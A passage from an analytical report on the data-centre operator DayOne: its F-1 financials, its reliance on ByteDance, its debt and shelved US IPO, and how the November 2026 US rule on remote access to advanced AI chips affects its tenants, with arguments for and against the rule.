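The best evidence on DayOne's customers is its F-1, the prospectus a foreign company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a listing. DayOne leases wholesale space, as GDS does, and most of its contracts run for 10 to 15 years on take-or-pay terms. Seven large technology companies made most of the bookings.

| From the F-1 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
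|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $484 million | $512 million |
| Net loss | $367 million | $77.2 million |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 69.4% | 69.2% |
| Second-largest customer's share | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| Malaysia's share of revenue | 81.5% | 87.0% |

DayOne does not name its largest customer in the filing but describes it as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. The technology news site The Information identified the customer as ByteDance, citing people with knowledge of the matter. There is little reason to doubt this, since the description and the Finnish sites both fit ByteDance. Press reports name Oracle as the second-largest customer.

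The Information also reported that ByteDance had committed to lease 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland by September 2026. It said ByteDance would use the capacity for video services and e-commerce transactions. The reported use is less certain than the tenant's identity, because a landlord's filing does not show what runs on a tenant's servers. Video work and AI work also overlap, since TikTok relies on AI to choose which videos to show.

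ByteDance supplies 69% of DayOne's revenue, but its 838 MW is only about 36% of bookings, probably because ByteDance moved in early while much of the capacity booked by others is still under construction. The Information reported that ByteDance's share would fall below half in DayOne's contracts for 2027. DayOne would still depend more on one tenant than GDS does, whose largest customer supplied about 30% of its revenue from 2023 to 2025.

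### Growth and borrowing

DayOne's revenue more than tripled year on year in the first half of 2026. Customers were paying for 666 MW at the end of June, up from 213 MW, according to *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026). The company's 2025 loss included $342 million in share-based pay for staff. Without that, and ignoring tax, DayOne would have lost about $25 million.

Cash is a bigger problem than these losses. DayOne spent $3.11 billion on land, buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, but its operations brought in only $14 million. Investors and lenders had to supply nearly all the rest. DayOne prefabricates parts of its data centres and finishes them in 8.5 to 12 months, at a cost 20% to 30% below its competitors' average, according to 智东西. Even at half of Lahti's cost per megawatt, the 1,328 MW under construction would cost more than €6 billion, some of which DayOne has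 already spent.

DayOne had $4.43 billion of interest-bearing loans at the end of June. Its adjusted EBITDA margin was 40.2% in the first half, according to 金融界's *DayOne拟登陆纳斯达克最高募资50亿美元，字节跳动贡献其近七成收入* (2026). At the first-half rate, adjusted EBITDA would be about $410 million a year. The loans were nearly 11 times that amount, compared with about 8 times for GDS on the same basis. The ratio should fall as new halls start to earn rent, unless DayOne borrows even faster to build more.

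### Why DayOne shelved its IPO

In February 2026 DayOne chose banks for a US initial public offering (IPO), hoping to raise about $5 billion at a valuation of up to $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Asian Firm DayOne Said to Pick Banks for $5 Billion US IPO* (2026). Bloomberg reported in March that DayOne was close to sending the SEC a confidential draft, as companies often do before they publish a prospectus. The Star gives 11 August as the date of a US filing, which may have been a draft. DayOne filed publicly in October and announced the filing on the 5th (DayOne, 2026).

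The case for buying the shares rested on long contracts and rising demand. Asia Tech Review's *DayOne* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that demand for data centres would grow 17% a year between 2025 and 2028. Goldman also argued that older buildings were increasingly unsuitable for AI, which would favour companies with new ones. DayOne had already found tenants for almost everything it was building.

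Sceptics could point to DayOne's dependence on one customer and its constant need for new money. A valuation of $20 billion was also high, at about 20 times DayOne's annualised first-half revenue and nearly double the roughly $11 billion implied by the Series C price in April. Relative to revenue, it was still far lower than the $30.6 billion valuation Firmus had sought with annual revenue of $51 million.

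In late September, DayOne was still planning to list as soon as November, despite higher interest rates and setbacks elsewhere in the industry, according to Reuters' *Data centre IPO hopefuls brave tougher market as investor scrutiny grows* (2026). Firmus abandoned its IPO on 9 October after investors objected to its valuation and debts. The data-centre operator AirTrunk then postponed a listing in Singapore.

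On 21 October people familiar with DayOne's plans said it might delay the IPO or cut it to between $2.5 billion and $3 billion, according to 钛媒体's *新加坡数据中心运营商DayOne据悉重新评估美国IPO计划*. Some Chinese coverage presented this as a company statement, but DayOne had declined to comment.

A month later Bloomberg reported that DayOne had shelved the IPO. Investors doubted that the high valuations of companies building AI infrastructure could last, according to 信報's *新加坡數據中心運營商DayOne傳暫緩美國IPO計劃*, and AI-related shares had become more volatile. The people who described the decision did not cite ByteDance's share of revenue or US export rules as reasons. DayOne could still list in 2027 if conditions improve. It had not made a final decision, according to 钛媒体's *受数据中心及市场担忧影响，DayOne据悉暂缓美国IPO计划*.

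In October, before the delay, DayOne arranged RM15 billion of debt (about $3.7 billion). If none of that replaces older loans, it would cover roughly seven months of construction at the rate DayOne spent in the first half. DayOne will probably need to raise more in 2027 whether or not it lists.

If DayOne has not listed by the end of 2030, a large enough majority of its private investors can require it to start a formal process for selling their shares, 郑 reports. GDS has also lost an opportunity, because at a valuation of $20 billion its stake in DayOne would have been worth nearly $20 per GDS ADS, well above the $12.46 at which the ADS traded in November.

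## What do US chip rules allow Chinese firms to run in DayOne's buildings?

A Chinese firm can run ordinary servers in a DayOne building without a US licence. Chinese firms could also rent as many advanced AI chips as they could pay for until 19 November 2026, when the US government began requiring a licence for data centres that give them remote access to American AI computing power above a set limit. The limit is equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and it doesn't apply to systems that recommend videos or products.

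### Owning, renting and smuggling

US export controls originally depended on where a chip went and who received it. The October 2022 controls covered chips sent to China. From November 2023 an exporter also needed a licence to supply an H100 to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chip stayed in Malaysia, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore could not buy H100s for a hall in Johor unless the exporter had a licence.

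ByteDance could, however, rent H100s from a Malaysian or American cloud company that bought them and installed them in the same Johor hall. BIS had advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

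Chinese firms began using this route early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives containing training data for use on about 300 rented Nvidia servers.

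Smuggling, by contrast, means delivering the chip itself to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week before the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

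### The AI Diffusion Rule and Malaysia's permits

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the spread of chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have divided countries into three groups. Close allies would have faced few limits, China would have remained largely cut off, and most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, would have had national quotas through 2027.

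BIS set the quota in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. Without special permissions, each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Those chips and their servers would need about 64 MW of power, so the rule could have severely restricted AI data centres in Johor.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. In the same announcement, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. A Chinese tenant in Johor that installed Huawei's chips to avoid the limits on Nvidia's would therefore still risk violating US export controls.

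On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export advanced American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. The permit requirement may catch smugglers who use Malaysia as a stopover, but it doesn't restrict Chinese firms that rent chips in Johor, because those chips stay in Malaysia.

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The bill would give BIS power over remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Many people thought BIS lacked that power under existing law.

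BIS was also starting to regulate remote access through licence conditions. Its January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China required buyers to screen their customers to prevent banned parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left this in doubt, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS also said genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had "until further notice".

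### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS (2026) announced the new rule in mid-November and said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The full text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" for AI throughout because a presidential order requires that term. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

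Two parts of the rule matter to DayOne. The first restricts renting out computing power anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include mainland China and Hong Kong. The limit on computing power is 12 million TPP (total processing performance).

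Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Computing power at linked data centres counts together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system.
- Indirect supply counts. If a data centre rents chips to a Thai reseller and the reseller rents them to a Beijing start-up, the start-up's use counts towards the limit.
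- A later change of use counts. A data centre that first serves Australian customers and later switches to Chinese ones can need a licence at that point, although the chips have not moved.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because BIS believes they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The other part of the rule is aimed at smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. This applies to all customers except companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, which are exempt as long as the party that ships or transfers the chips files reports. These are due monthly, according to Stan.

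The American exemption covers only this second requirement. An American cloud company that rents chips to a Chinese customer above the limit still needs a licence under the first. The table shows how the two requirements combine for advanced chips in a DayOne hall in Johor.

| Who owns and uses the chips | Before 19 November 2026 | New shipments since then |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance owns and uses them | Licence required | Licence required |
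| A Singapore cloud company owns them and rents them to ByteDance | No licence | Licence required to ship to Malaysia, and ByteDance's use also counts towards the 12 million TPP limit |
| An American cloud company owns them and rents them to ByteDance | No licence | Licence required above 12 million TPP, except for recommendation systems |
| An American company owns them and uses them itself | No licence | No licence if the shipper files reports |

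BIS does not require data centres to switch off chips they have already installed. But data centres that were giving Chinese companies more than the limit before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one after that, they "face future export restrictions". BIS says it will judge applications case by case.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

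A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s would reach the limit of 12 million. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kW, so 760 chips need about 1 MW. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the limit.

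The 300 servers that The Wall Street Journal described would probably have been well over that threshold. If each held eight H100s, they had a total of about 38 million TPP.

But a firm can still train a large model below the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. That would take about five months on 760 chips. Today's leading models need far more computing power, so the limit would slow a firm trying to match them much more than one repeating DeepSeek's work.

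ByteDance's reported 838 MW commitment to DayOne is more than 800 times the power that 760 H100s need, but this comparison does not show how much of that capacity holds controlled chips. Some of the 838 MW may not be built yet, and a large video service needs a lot of ordinary processors and storage, which the rule does not cover. Some of the advanced chips may run TikTok's recommendations, which are exempt.

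The comparison does show that ByteDance could easily exceed the limit. If it filled just 0.2% of that capacity, at one site or linked sites, with rented H100s for other AI work, the supplier would need a licence. For a tenant this large, the exemption and BIS's licensing decisions matter much more than the exact limit.

### What the rule means for DayOne

DayOne has not said how much of its tenants' equipment the rule affects, so any estimate has to rely on the rule's text and what is known about DayOne's customers.

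DayOne's tenants normally bring their own chips, so they or their suppliers should usually be responsible for getting a licence. When a data centre changes its use, however, BIS places that duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", which could include a landlord. BIS also expects data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. DayOne will probably have to ask tenants which chips they have and who uses them, even though it cannot see what runs on their servers.

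Under US chip rules, ByteDance can keep using ordinary servers for video storage and online shopping. It can also rent advanced chips for TikTok's recommendations, although a supplier that doesn't qualify for the American exemption would need a licence to send new ones to Malaysia. If ByteDance trains or runs large language models there on rented chips above the limit, its supplier must apply for a licence.

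US chip rules threaten ByteDance's AI plans more than DayOne's rent. Under DayOne's long take-or-pay contracts, a tenant that cannot get chips should still have to pay, unless the contract lets it leave when the law changes. For DayOne, the greater risk is to new orders, because ByteDance has less reason to book another AI hall in Johor if it cannot be sure of getting the chips to fill it.

The rule makes American tenants more valuable to DayOne. Oracle, reportedly its second-largest customer, can still receive chips in Malaysia without a licence if the shipper files reports. But Oracle is a cloud company, and any chips it rents to Chinese customers would count towards the limit.

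The AI campus that DayOne is planning with Firmus in Batam is a harder case. Indonesia is one of the five countries, and Firmus is Australian. Morrison Foerster reads the exemption as covering qualifying American end users as well as recipients, so Meta's role as the main tenant may help the project qualify. If it does not, the project will need licences.

GDS's minority stake probably matters less, because the rule is based on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. Suppliers may still ask about GDS, DayOne's other Chinese investors and William Huang's reported role as chairman when they check who owns the site.

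### Should the United States restrict remote access?

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". A ban on sending chips to a company in Shanghai achieves little if that company can train the same model on rented chips in Johor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as the easiest option for restricted buyers. BIS also argues that advanced models could help foreign militaries and intelligence agencies develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks and spread disinformation.

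One argument for letting Chinese firms rent chips is that the chips stay outside China, where the US government can still cut off access. A smuggled chip is much harder to recover. But a Chinese firm can copy a finished model home in hours and keep it after the rental ends, so renting gives Washington more control over future work than over models that already exist.

The rule could also drive investment away from South-East Asia. The new licences affect even companies in Malaysia that have no Chinese customers, and a Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence where an American rival does not. Supporters can answer that American companies are among the region's largest investors and keep their access. Their access protects construction in Johor more than it protects local cloud companies. Singapore's government is reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export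 Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the bill in Congress to restrict remote access would probably limit American innovation too. The new rule avoids part of this problem because it does not restrict American companies' own use of chips, but those companies may lose Chinese cloud customers.

Enforcement will be difficult. A Chinese firm could rent through a shell company or spread its work across unlinked sites, each below the limit. It could also claim to be training a recommendation system while training a language model. Both can use the same chips, and an inspector could not tell them apart by looking at the data hall.

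Supporters can reply that large data centres are easier to watch than smugglers, because they stay in one place and keep records of customers and payments. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or adding their companies to its trade blacklist. These threats give governments a reason to cooperate, but they don't help an operator identify who is behind a shell company.

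Another objection is that the rule will push Chinese firms towards domestic chips sooner. Work that cannot go to Johor may go to data centres in China, and GDS could gain some of the tenants that DayOne loses. But Beijing was already pressing companies to buy Chinese chips while renting was lawful, so continuing to allow rentals would not have stopped the shift. The rule would still increase demand for domestic chips, and its effect on Chinese AI depends on whether Huawei and its rivals can make enough of them. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

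US policy on Chinese access is also inconsistent. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, yet BIS will consider licences to sell it to companies in China. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that those sales increase China's ability to develop better models. The November rule treats renting more like buying, since both can now require a licence, but restricting rentals in Malaysia will achieve much less if BIS approves many sales in China.

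Lawyers have also criticised the drafting. Morrison Foerster argues that BIS makes contestable claims about whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely were lawful. It advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still revise the text. The licence deadline for existing data centres is only 29 days later, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.
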